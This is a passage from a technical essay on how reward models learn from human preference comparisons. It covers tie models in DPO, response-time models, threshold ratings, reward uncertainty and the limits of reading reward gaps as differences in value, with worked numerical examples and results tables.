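$$r = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(\text{response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{response})} + \text{a constant for the prompt},$$

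where $\pi$ is the probability that the model being trained gives the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for a fixed reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the two models together. The constant cancels in a reward gap. A tie model can therefore replace the Bradley–Terry model in DPO just as it can in a reward model.

Chen and colleagues did this with both the Rao–Kupper and the Davidson formulas, for translation and summarization. They set the tie parameter so that two equally good responses would tie half the time, rather than estimating it. They also used automatic scores, not people, to identify ties. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, a measure of translation quality. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores as a tied pair.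 For summaries, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO, then called the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt a tie. A small gap could come from a pair that readers found hard to judge as easily as from two nearly equal summaries, so these "ties" may include both.

Adding tied pairs to the training data made translations and summaries worse with ordinary DPO, but not with the tie models. Training on ties with these models gave about the same performance as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and kept the trained model closer to the reference model.

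The effect on reward gaps was larger. This table shows the gaps for new translation pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Training | Clear pairs, mean gap (standard deviation) | Tied pairs, mean gap (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 (12.0) | 0.7 (13.2) |
| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 (3.3) | 0.4 (4.8) |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 (4.3) | 0.0 (1.3) |
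| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 (5.8) | 0.0 (2.0) |

The average gap for tied pairs is near zero in every row, but the standard deviations show that ordinary DPO on clear pairs often produced very large gaps in either direction for translations of nearly equal quality. For a model trained only on clear preferences, a large gap is therefore not a reliable sign that one response is much better. Training on ties with either tie model made the gaps for near-equal translations much smaller.

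*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a similar method based on Rao and Kupper's threshold, describes the threshold as capturing uncertainty and noise in the strengths of the two responses. But its ties are pairs to which GPT-4 had given the same quality score. In the paper's example, both responses say that Ninette de Valois was a dancer and choreographer who founded the Royal Ballet, and both score 8.5. The responses are nearly equal, and nothing suggests that GPT-4 was unsure about them. Each tie moves the two rewards closer together, which is sensible for these responses but would be a mistake for a pair on which the judge was unsure.

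Liu, Ge and Zhu used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to look for ties among more than 160,000 pairs of responses, asking whether the two were "equally good". Llama 3 labeled 847 pairs as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (about 2%), far below the 30% to 40% of draws in the arenas. The arenas used different responses and judges, but the wording of the question probably lowered the rates too. "Equally good" is an unnatural description of two equally bad responses, and a judge that can't tell which response is better has no reason to answer yes.

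They then trained one language model with ordinary DPO and another with the Rao–Kupper version, and had Llama or Qwen compare the outputs. The Rao–Kupper model won more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose, and did best when every pair was a tie. But when every pair is a tie, Rao–Kupper training should leave the model unchanged. DPO normally starts from an exact copy of the reference model, where all reward gaps are zero, and zero is already the best gap for a tied pair. The win over ordinary DPO in that case would then mean only that no training was better than training on arbitrarily chosen winners.

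Liu, Ge and Zhu say the main limitation of their study is that it lacks ties from human evaluators. MultiPref's annotators could call a tie, so their ratings could be used for a first test of whether these methods work as well on human ties. But MultiPref has only one tie option, so we still wouldn't know how many of the annotators who chose it found the responses equal and how many couldn't tell which was better.

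## What response times and ratings of single options add

An interface can also record how long each evaluator takes to choose. People usually decide faster when one option seems much better than the other, so response times may contain information about value that choices don't. Collecting times takes almost no effort, while confidence and strength ratings take evaluators extra work. Researchers can also ask people to rate each response by itself, for example as "bad", "acceptable" or "good".

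### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain choices and response times together with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, an evaluator who compares A and B keeps a running total of the evidence. Evidence for A raises the total and evidence for B lowers it. On average the total changes by $v$ per minute. This is the drift, and it stands for the value gap. Noise also pushes the total up and down, with a variance of $s^2$ per minute. The evaluator picks A when the total reaches a boundary at $a$ and picks B when it reaches $-a$, so a more cautious evaluator has a higher boundary. The chance of choosing A and the mean time are

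$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right).$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of $2av/s^2$, so choices alone determine only this combination of drift, boundary and noise. The gap is 0.405 for any 60–40 split.

The mean time adds a second equation. For a 60–40 split, the tanh term is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the mean time is $0.2\,a/v$. Suppose the boundary is 1 for both of our pairs. The close pair has a drift of 0.25 and a mean time of 0.8 minutes. The unclear pair has a drift of 2.5 and a mean time of 0.08 minutes, or about 5 seconds. (The noise variance has to be 1.23 for the close pair and 12.3 for the unclear pair to produce the 60–40 splits.)

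With the same boundary, evaluators who are unsure about a drug dose answer ten times as fast, because the extra noise carries the total to one side or the other within seconds. We might expect them to take longer.

There is a simple way to get the drift from choices and times. When evaluators stop, their total is $a$ or $-a$, so for a 60–40 split it averages $0.6a - 0.4a = 0.2a$. The total grows by $v$ per minute on average, so this must also equal $v$ times the mean time. Therefore

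$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{\text{share choosing A} - \text{share choosing B}}{\text{mean time}},$$

which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the summaries and 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 for the drug answers. The noise doesn't appear in this formula, so it works even if one pair is much noisier than the other.

### Caution and reading time

The formula gives only the drift divided by the boundary, and evaluators may set a higher boundary for drug answers. Suppose the boundary for the unclear pair is 10 and the noise variance is 123. The split is still 60–40, but the mean time is now 0.2 × 10/2.5 = 0.8 minutes, the same as for the close pair. The drift, the boundary and the standard deviation of the noise are all ten times as large as for the close pair, and multiplying all three by the same number doesn't change the choices or the times.

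People could easily behave this way. Evaluators might know how large the drift is but not which option it favours, and stop as soon as they are 60% sure for either pair. They would then stop at a total of 1 for the summaries, the close pair, with a noise variance of 1.23, and at 10 for the drug answers, the unclear pair, with a noise variance of 123. Their response times would be identical for the two pairs. Response times distinguish the pairs only if evaluators stop at the same amount of evidence, rather than the same level of confidence.

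Recorded times also include reading. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) note in *Preference Learning with Response Time* that this part of the recorded time may be roughly constant for pictures but depend on the text in language tasks. Suppose again that the boundary is 1 for both pairs, and that people need one minute to read the summaries and two minutes to read the drug answers. The total times are then 1.8 and 2.08 minutes. Without correcting for reading, the formula would give drifts of 0.11 and 0.10, so the drug answers would seem slightly closer in value than the summaries.

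### Which option is better if the noise can take any form

So far we have assumed that errors are as likely to favour one option as the other. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, drop this assumption and require only that errors average to zero. Then choices alone can't even show which option is better. A's share of choices shows how often A seems better, but A could seem slightly better most of the time and much worse the rest.

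Their example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they choose the sure payment 60% of the time. The sure payment is never better by more than 0.83 in utility, while the lottery can be better by as much as 2.31. On average, the lottery is better by about 0.05, even though the person chooses it only 40% of the time. An analyst who assumed symmetric errors would conclude that the person prefers the sure payment.

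Response times can prevent this mistake if people answer faster when they perceive a larger difference. Write $p$ for A's share, and $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ for the fractions of A choices and B choices that take no longer than $t$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A is at least as good as B, whatever the shape of the errors, if

$$(1-p)\,F_B(t) \le p\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

In other words, if we start timing all the evaluators at once and count their answers as they come in, A must never fall behind. If A is also ahead at some point, it is strictly better.

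In the lottery example, the fastest 20 answers in 100 would all be for the lottery, because only the lottery ever has an advantage above 0.83. Neither option meets the condition, because the sure payment trails at first and the lottery trails at the end. The analyst therefore learns only not to trust the 60–40 split. Data from the drift-diffusion model always meet the condition for the better option.

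The condition compares A choices with B choices from the same pair, so it doesn't matter if evaluators are more cautious about drugs than about summaries. But it gives only the direction of the preference, so it would favour A in both the close pair and the unclear pair without showing which value gap is larger.

Another result by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can be used to rank value gaps even if the spread differs from pair to pair, provided that errors are symmetric. In the close pair, 40 evaluators in 100 see B as better. The perceived gap varies symmetrically around the value gap of 0.25, so another 40 must see A as better by more than 0.5, twice the value gap. These are the fastest 40 of the 60 who choose A, and the slowest of them takes as long as an evaluator who perceives a gap of 0.5. In the unclear pair, the same calculation gives the time for a perceived gap of 5. If the time in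 minutes were 1 divided by the perceived gap, it would be 2 minutes for the close pair and 12 seconds for the unclear pair, and the shorter time would indicate that the unclear pair has the larger value gap.

This comparison works only if a perceived gap of a given size leads to the same response time in both pairs. If evaluators are slow because they lack confidence, and confidence depends on the perceived gap divided by the spread, the close pair and the unclear pair again have the same response times.

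Many experiments find that harder choices take longer, whether people are choosing the larger of two numbers or their favourite colour. But a utility difference estimated from choices is again measured only relative to the noise, so we can't learn from these experiments how long people take when both the value gap and the noise are large.

### Training on choices and times

Sawarni and colleagues use the drift formula to train reward models, setting the boundary and the noise variance to 1 for every pair. If the boundary is unknown, their method gives the reward gap divided by the boundary. With both set to 1, a 60–40 split can only have a drift of 0.203 and a mean time of 0.99. The model therefore cannot account for two 60–40 pairs with mean times of 0.8 and 0.08.

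If the assumptions hold, response times mainly help with lopsided splits. According to the paper's variance formulas, adding times reduces the variance of the estimated gap by less than 3% for a single 60–40 pair, but by about 91% for a single 99–1 pair. Once nearly everyone chooses A, a larger gap barely changes the choices, but it still makes people choose faster.

Their training method starts with rough estimates of the reward gap and the mean time, then corrects for small errors in both. A researcher can estimate the mean time from the recorded times or calculate it from the first estimate of the reward gap. The calculation relies on the fixed noise variance, which can change the results greatly. For our two pairs with a boundary of 1, it gives final estimates of 0.24 and 0.39 instead of 0.25 and 2.5. In Sawarni and colleagues' tests on synthetic and semi-synthetic data, including an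 image-preference task, the method did better than training on choices alone.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, used human response times from an experiment on payments at different dates. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to 100 choices by each person and predicted 40 others with an average error rate of 6%. Adding response times to the choice data improved the predictions and made people appear more patient. The model probably predicted too much variation in the times themselves, because about 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, while even a very skewed distribution such as the exponential has only 86% of its values within one standard deviation of its mean.

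Preference datasets rarely contain 100 similar choices by one person. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate a population's average preference when each anonymous person makes only one choice. Dividing the average choice by the average time doesn't work. Suppose, as in the example of the Pell Grant, 60% of people prefer an answer without the grant by 1 and 40% prefer the answer with it by 10. The average preference is then 3.4 in favour of including the grant. With a boundary and noise variance of 1, the first group takes 0.76 minutes on average and the second takes 0.10. Dividing the average choice by the average time gives 0.11 in favour of leaving the grant out, because this method gives more weight to people who decide slowly.

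Their estimator corrects this by giving fast answers much more weight. It counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the time, and takes the average. For a boundary of 1, the formula for the weights gives:

| Response time (minutes) | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Echenique and colleagues prove that this average is right for any mixture of preferences, and that no other smooth weighting has this property. If the boundary is unknown, they estimate it from the response times, relying mostly on the fastest ones, so a few accidental clicks could distort the estimate.

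The proof assumes that all evaluators have the same boundary and noise. Suppose instead that a fifth of them spend two minutes checking the drug dose and the rest choose at random after six seconds. The random choices cancel out on average, and each careful answer has a weight of only 0.004. With a boundary of 1, the estimated average gap would be 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.0008, although everyone who checked the dose knows that one answer is much better.

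Echenique and colleagues tested the estimator on synthetic data and on the human choices and response times from the payments experiment. It did as well as an estimator given the boundary, while an estimate from choices alone remained biased with any amount of data. They also point out that standard preference datasets for language models don't record response times.

### Ranking comparisons by speed

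*ResponseRank* (2025) relies on a weaker assumption. It supposes only that faster answers mean stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. The method ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and puts an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the end. Training then favours reward gaps that follow this order. For a group of two, where $d_1$ is the reward gap for the faster choice and $d_2$ the gap for the slower one, the model gives the observed order the probability

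$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

The probability of ranking the faster choice first, the slower one second and a gap of zero last is 0.31 if the faster choice has a gap of 1 and the slower one a gap of 0.4, but 0.21 if we swap the gaps. If a group contains one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

Grouping by annotator removes differences in people's overall speed, but one annotator may still be more careful with drug answers than with summaries. Grouping by topic as well would solve this, but the method would then never compare response times for drug answers with those for summaries, so response times could no longer be used to detect that the value gap between the drug answers is larger.

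*ResponseRank* used simulated response times, some from a drift-diffusion model and others from a Bradley–Terry model with a formula for time. Each group of comparisons had its own random speed. The method needed 61% to 83% as much data as ordinary Bradley–Terry training to do equally well. This advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the times, so it came from the information in the times.

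*ResponseRank* used agreement between annotators in place of response time in its experiment with language models. Agreement can't separate the close pair from the unclear pair, since evaluators agree equally often on both. None of these four works tested human response times on pairs of texts, where reading speed and guessing are likely to matter most.

### Rating each response against two thresholds

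A rating of a single response compares it with a standard outside the pair. Fang and colleagues use such ratings to estimate a mean $r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, assuming that people's perceptions of its quality follow a bell curve. This is the Thurstone model with independent errors, so the difference in perceived quality between two responses has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$.

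The proof that comparisons can't determine the means and standard deviations relies on the Thurstone model's choice probabilities staying the same when all of these values are multiplied by the same positive number, or when the same number is added to every mean. This shows only that the dataset needs a zero point and a unit, but comparisons leave much more undetermined when each response appears in only one comparison.

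To fix the means and standard deviations, Fang and colleagues add two quality thresholds, a lower one at $\tau_1$ and an upper one at $\tau_2$. We can think of these as the standards for "acceptable" and "good". Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of ratings that put a response above each threshold, and let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1.$$

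Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and B has a mean quality of 0 in both pairs. For the pairs to have spreads of 1 and 10, each summary must have a standard deviation of 0.71 and each drug answer must have one of 7.07.

| Response | Mean quality | Above the lower threshold | Above the upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.25 | 96% | 14% |
| Summary B | 0 | 92% | 8% |
| Drug answer A | 2.5 | 69% | 58% |
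| Drug answer B | 0 | 56% | 44% |

Most ratings of the summaries fall between the thresholds, while few ratings of the drug answers do. For drug answer A, $z_1$ is 0.495 and $z_2$ is 0.212, so the standard deviation is 2/0.283 = 7.07 and the mean is −1 + 7.07 × 0.495 = 2.5. The same calculation for the other responses gives a value gap of 0.25 between the summaries and 2.5 between the drug answers, so three-category rating scales are enough in principle to tell the pairs apart.

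The estimates for the drug answers need many ratings, though. If 61% of answer A's ratings were above the upper threshold instead of 58%, its estimated standard deviation would rise to 9.2 and its estimated mean to 3.6.

Raters also have to apply the same standards to both kinds of response. If they set the thresholds for drug answers at −10 and 10, the shares for those answers would be exactly the same as for the summaries. The researcher would then find a value gap of 0.25 for both pairs, much as a higher boundary can hide the difference in response times.

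The assumption that errors are independent is also questionable. Someone who remembers the wrong dose will overrate B and underrate A, which makes the spread of the difference between the ratings larger than it would be with independent errors. In the extreme case, two standard deviations of 7.07 would combine to 14.1 instead of 10.

### Did the thresholds recover the evaluators' spread?

Few preference datasets label each response "bad", "acceptable" or "good", so Fang and colleagues created these labels automatically. In one version, they used scores from Skywork, an existing reward model. In others, they had one of two DeepSeek language models score each response on six qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and combined the scores. They set the thresholds so that the lowest quarter of scores counted as "bad" and the highest quarter as "good".

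They trained reward models on four datasets with several votes per pair. In one, PersonalLLM, the votes came from ten reward models rather than from people. They used the vote shares as soft labels and dropped every pair with an exactly even split. The table shows some RewardBench results, in percent, for models with three and eight billion parameters. The Gaussian model estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each response.

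| Training data and model size | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian, no thresholds | Gaussian, Skywork thresholds | Gaussian, DeepSeek-V4-Pro thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 3 billion | 71.7 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| HelpSteer3, 3 billion | 79.4 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 |
| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 |

Without thresholds, the Gaussian model performed about as well as Bradley–Terry overall. It was better on MultiPref, but with a one-billion-parameter model it was worse on the other three datasets. Thresholds usually improved accuracy, sometimes by a lot.

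The improvement may have little to do with the spread. On their own, the Skywork anchor scored 93.1% on RewardBench and the DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchor scored 86.1%. A reward model trained on labels from such strong judges learns which responses are good, which could raise its accuracy even if its estimates of the spread were useless.

Fang and colleagues also found that, without thresholds, the estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated across responses. Adding thresholds weakened the correlation, which they take as evidence that the model had separated quality from uncertainty. A weaker correlation is compatible with that, but it doesn't show that the new standard deviations are right. To check that, we would need to compare them with the variation in people's own ratings.

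In a simulation with known true values, the model with thresholds recovered both the means and the standard deviations well. It still beat the plain Gaussian model when up to 40% of the threshold labels were wrong. But the simulation drew the threshold labels and the choices from the same distribution of perceived quality, while in the experiments on real data, the choices came mostly from people and the threshold labels came from a model.

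This difference matters because a reward model gives the same response the same score every time. The DeepSeek judges should do nearly the same, since they ran at a temperature of zero to make their answers as repeatable as possible. When the scores don't vary, the share of a response's ratings above a threshold is always 0% or 100%, and the formula for the standard deviation has no solution.

Training can still produce an estimate, because the network pools similar responses. If Skywork rates some answers about rare drugs highly and others poorly, and the network can't tell which are which, it will learn a large standard deviation for all of them. That standard deviation partly reflects how hard Skywork's scores are to predict from the text. People's votes on the pairs also affect it, but we can't tell from the votes how much of it is the evaluators' own spread.

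Labels from people would solve this problem, but one rating per person, like one choice per person, can't separate doubt from disagreement. The model's uncertainty estimate can still be useful. When Fang and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of several responses, they got better results by penalising responses with a large standard deviation, at least as judged by another reward model.

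HelpSteer2 could provide a more direct test, since three to five people scored each of its responses on a five-point scale. Researchers could place the thresholds on this scale and check whether the responses with the largest estimated standard deviations also get the most varied scores in new ratings. Having the same people score some responses again after a few days would show how much of that variation comes from individuals wavering and how much from stable disagreement between them.

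## What a reward gap can and cannot be used for

If a reward model fits unlimited comparisons perfectly, the reward gap between A and B is the log-odds that an evaluator from the same pool, following the same instructions, would pick A. A gap of 0.405 means a 60% chance, 1.1 means 75%, and 4.6 means 99%.

The reward gap depends on the pool of evaluators as well as on the texts. If everyone who compared the two drug answers had read the leaflet first, the gap between the same answers would be about 5. A single reward can't be interpreted on its own, because adding the same number to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every gap unchanged.

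### Predicting choices and picking the best response

A reward gap can be used to predict choices on both the close pair and the unclear pair, since evaluators split 60–40 on each, but only if the reward model is well calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty, checked calibration by grouping similar predictions and comparing each group's average prediction with how often the labels agreed. For models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the average difference was below 10 percentage points. The smaller models tended to be slightly overconfident in their firm predictions.

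A network can be well calibrated on average and still make large errors on particular pairs. The network that couldn't distinguish common painkillers from rare drugs would pass a calibration check on a mixture of the two, even though its predictions were wrong for both.

Picking the best of several responses requires only that the rewards be in the right order. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models this way in *RewardBench 2*. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. The quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on the benchmark, which mostly measures how often a model picks the one correct response among four. So a developer can choose well among responses without knowing what the size of a gap means, as long as the response that evaluators choose more often is the better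 one.

The gap between the highest reward and the average is a poor guide to how much picking the top response improved quality. Suppose all 16 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest reward will be about 0.88 above the average because of error alone, a gap that would normally predict a 71–29 split.

### Reinforcement learning on reward differences

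In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters too. A common objective is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model, with a number $\beta$ that sets how heavy the penalty is. At the best solution, training has multiplied the odds of giving A rather than B by

$$e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, the value that Malik and colleagues used in most of their training runs, a gap of 0.405 multiplies the odds by about 3,300. A language model that started out giving A and B equally often would end up giving A more than 99.9% of the time. Training usually stops well before this point, but it still pushes the model toward A, so an answer that 60% of evaluators prefer can become the one the model nearly always gives. This makes little difference for the summaries, but for the drug answers it is a large gain if the majority has the right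 dose and a large loss if it doesn't.

Many algorithms also rescale the rewards first. GRPO, a widely used one, generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This can magnify very small gaps:

| Rewards of eight responses to one prompt | Standard deviation | Largest gap above zero, after rescaling |
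|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.01, four at 0 | 0.005 | 2 |
| Four at 0.405, four at 0 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Four at 4.6, four at 0 | 2.3 | 2 |
| One at 0.405, six at 0, one at −10 | 3.3 | 0.12 |

In the first three rows, training pushes equally hard towards the higher-scoring responses, even though the original gaps predict splits of 50–50, 60–40 and 99–1. In the last row, one terrible response shrinks the same gap of 0.405 to almost nothing.

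More accurate rewards wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose a reward model had the true values, so that four summaries scored 0.25 above the other four and four drug answers scored 2.5 above the other four. After rescaling, both gaps would be 2. A developer who wants training to emphasize drug doses more than dates would have to leave out the division or weight the prompts separately.

### Filtering pairs by gap size

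Developers can also use the gap to decide which pairs to focus on. Some drop pairs with small gaps because the labels look like noise. Others focus on them instead. *RewardUQ* lists methods that treat a small gap as a sign of uncertainty about which response people prefer. An active-learning system, which chooses the pairs to label next, might send such pairs back to evaluators.

Both policies treat the close pair and the unclear pair alike. Dropping the summaries does little harm, but dropping the drug answers loses a chance to teach the language model the right dose. Collecting more labels from the same people isn't much better, since it would only measure the 60–40 split more precisely. Only the drug answers need further review, and it should come from a pharmacist.

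Anyone who keeps only pairs with large reward gaps assumes that agreement means accuracy. If nearly all evaluators prefer an answer with the wrong dose because it is fluent, that pair will have a large gap and be kept.

### Weighing a gain against a cost

Suppose now that A costs 1 unit of value more than B to provide, perhaps because users have to wait longer for it. (A 2% chance of a harm worth 50 units would have the same expected cost.)

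| | Close pair | Unclear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Value gap | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Value gap minus cost | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Better choice | B | A |

Any rule that uses only the reward gap must give the same result for both pairs. Choosing A loses 0.75 on the summaries, and choosing B gives up 1.5 on the drug answers. Converting rewards into units of value at a fixed rate doesn't help, because both gaps would convert to the same number.

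The table assumes that the developer knows A is better, but they can't be sure of this from a single label per pair. Suppose they initially think either option is equally likely to be better, and the label then favours A. The label has about a 60% chance of being right. Suppose also that they know how large the difference is, but not which option is better, and can ask an expert who always identifies the better one.

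For the summaries, A isn't worth its cost even if the label is right. No answer from the expert could change the decision, so the check is worth nothing. For the drug answers, A brings a net gain of 1.5 if the label is right and a net loss of 3.5 if it is wrong, since the user then gets the worse answer and still pays the cost. Trusting the label gives an average of

$$0.6 \times 1.5 - 0.4 \times 3.5 = -0.5,$$

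so without a check the developer should choose B. With a check, they can choose A only when it is better, for an average gain of 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. They should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.9 for the expert's opinion.

A developer who sees only reward gaps cannot tell the two kinds of pair apart, and may therefore skip checks worth making. Suppose half the pairs are like the summaries and half are like the drug answers, so that a check is worth 0.45 on average. If each check costs 0.6, this developer would buy none. A developer who could recognise the drug answers would check only those, for a net gain of 0.3 on each.

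### Evaluators' doubt and the reward model's uncertainty

Some reward models report an error bar with each reward. A wide error bar usually means that there was too little data to estimate the reward precisely, not that people find the response hard to judge. *RewardUQ* separates this uncertainty from the variation in evaluators' choices, which would remain even if the reward model were perfect. The Bradley–Terry formula treats each reward as a fixed number and attributes all of this variation to chance in the choice itself, like the toss of a weighted coin.

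The usual methods measure uncertainty of the second kind. An ensemble consists of several reward models, or several small output layers on one language model, each with a different random starting point. The average of their scores is the reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of scores from one network by scoring the response several times with different random parts of the network switched off. A Bayesian linear head calculates how far the last layer's weights could move while still fitting the data reasonably well.

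More comparisons make the estimate of the reward gap more precise, but we can't tell from them whether the value gap is 0.25 or 2.5. After 10,000 comparisons with a 60–40 split, the standard error of the reward gap is about 0.02 for both the close pair and the unclear pair.

An error bar can also be wide when evaluators have no doubts. If a reward model was trained on no Japanese text, its ensemble members may give very different rewards to two Japanese answers that every Japanese speaker would rank the same way. The members can also agree and be wrong, because they all learn from the same labels. If most evaluators misremember a dose, every member can learn the same mistake.

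Two members of an ensemble can also give different rewards while predicting exactly the same choices. If one member's rewards are all 5 higher than the other's, the standard deviation of their rewards is large, but their gaps are identical for every pair. *RewardUQ* avoids this in its ensembles by adding a penalty that keeps each member's rewards centred near zero.

### Reward models that predict a distribution

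A fitted reward distribution comes closer to measuring evaluators' doubt. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary comparisons to train a reward model that predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. The model averages the Bradley–Terry probability over all the gaps the two distributions allow. Wider distributions pull this average towards 50–50. A gap of exactly 0.405 predicts a 60% chance of choosing A, and so does an average gap of about 2.6 with a standard deviation of 10. The second description looks a lot like the unclear pair, but a 60–40 split fits both descriptions equally well.

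Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out that a standard deviation means little without the distance between the means. They therefore measure uncertainty by how much a response's distribution overlaps with those of other responses. If we give the two responses in each pair equal standard deviations, the overlap between A and B is

$$e^{-(\text{value gap})^2 / (4 \times \text{spread}^2)},$$

which is 0.98 for both of our pairs. Even a model that had somehow found the correct means and standard deviations would lose the difference between the pairs at this step.

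One experiment reversed a share of the training labels, from none to all of them, and used the overlap on benchmark responses to measure the model's uncertainty. Uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed, then fell. With every label reversed, the model was about as certain as with none reversed, but it preferred the opposite responses. Fitted uncertainty therefore rises as the labels split more evenly, whatever the reason for the split, and is low when evaluators all make the same mistake.

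The measure also rises on unfamiliar material. Uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese data than on ordinary chat. The people who labelled those data may have been no less sure of their choices, so a high value could mean divided labels or unfamiliar material.

A reward model's uncertainty estimate can still be useful in training. Sun, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a multiple of it from each reward, which lowered rewards most for responses the reward model couldn't score reliably. To check whether quality was improving, they scored the responses with a second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data. Its scores began to collapse after about 1,500 steps with ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards and after about 3,000 with the uncertainty penalty. This test can reveal errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors the evaluators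 made throughout, because both reward models would have learned those.

### How reward models score equally good answers

So far we have assumed the true values. Questions with several plainly equal answers let us test directly whether a reward gap implies a difference in value. Malik and colleagues wrote 102 such prompts for the Ties part of RewardBench 2. One of them, a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has seven correct answers and countless wrong ones.

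A reward model's final score is 60% accuracy and 40% margin. For accuracy, every correct answer must get a higher reward than every wrong one. For margin, the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose the correct answers "red", "green" and "violet" get rewards of 5, 4 and 2, and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1. The model passes on accuracy but fails on margin, because the gap between correct and wrong answers is only 1, while the gap among the correct answers is 3. If the wrong answer had scored −2, the model would have passed on both.

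This standard is lenient, because a model can get full marks even with a gap of 3 between "red" and "violet", which predicts that 95% of evaluators would choose "red". Even so, the model with the highest overall score in the published results scored only 81.2 on Ties, and the best Ties score among the leading models was 90.6.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, propose a stricter test. They sort the responses to a prompt into classes of equal value, write $u$ for the class, and choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ below which a reward gap counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response gets a clearly higher reward, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses count as tied:

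$$P(r_a > r_b + \epsilon \mid u_a > u_b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(|r_a - r_b| \le \epsilon \mid u_a = u_b).$$

A reward model can be very good at ranking responses of different quality and bad at recognising equally good ones. For example, if each quality class is worth 1 more than the one below it, and the reward adds an error spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, every better response still gets the higher reward. But with a tolerance of 0.1, the model classifies 81% of equally good pairs as different. Raising the tolerance makes it miss real differences between neighbouring classes, and the average of its accuracy on equally good pairs and on neighbouring-class pairs can never exceed 5/6.

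Real reward models behave similarly. When the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, an early Skywork model gave a reward of −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, got −18.8. If the gap between the two winners is read as log-odds, evaluators would choose Djokovic more than 60 million times for each time they chose Farah. People may well prefer the more famous name, but no collection of comparisons could support odds that high.

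Viswanathan and colleagues regard preferences between equally useful answers as artefacts of personal context, interpretation or bias. But a Bradley–Terry model is supposed to predict choices, so if 90% of evaluators would pick Djokovic when forced to choose, even if only because his name is famous, a reward gap of 2.2 is correct. The mistake is to read that gap as a difference in usefulness. Equally good answers are guaranteed equal rewards only if evaluators choose evenly between them.

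### Replacing rewards with ranks

To remedy this, they sort responses into clusters and give the clusters whole-number ranks in order, starting with the lowest. They score each response four times with dropout and estimate the probability that two rewards differ by less than some amount. Responses go in the same cluster if that probability is high enough for every pair in it.

The table shows results on the Ties prompts, in percent. The tolerance was a tenth of the variation in rewards within each prompt, after rescaling. The last two columns give the accuracy part of the ordinary Ties score.

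| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered | Accuracy, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 | 99.0 | 74.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 | 88.2 | 67.7 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 | 35.3 |
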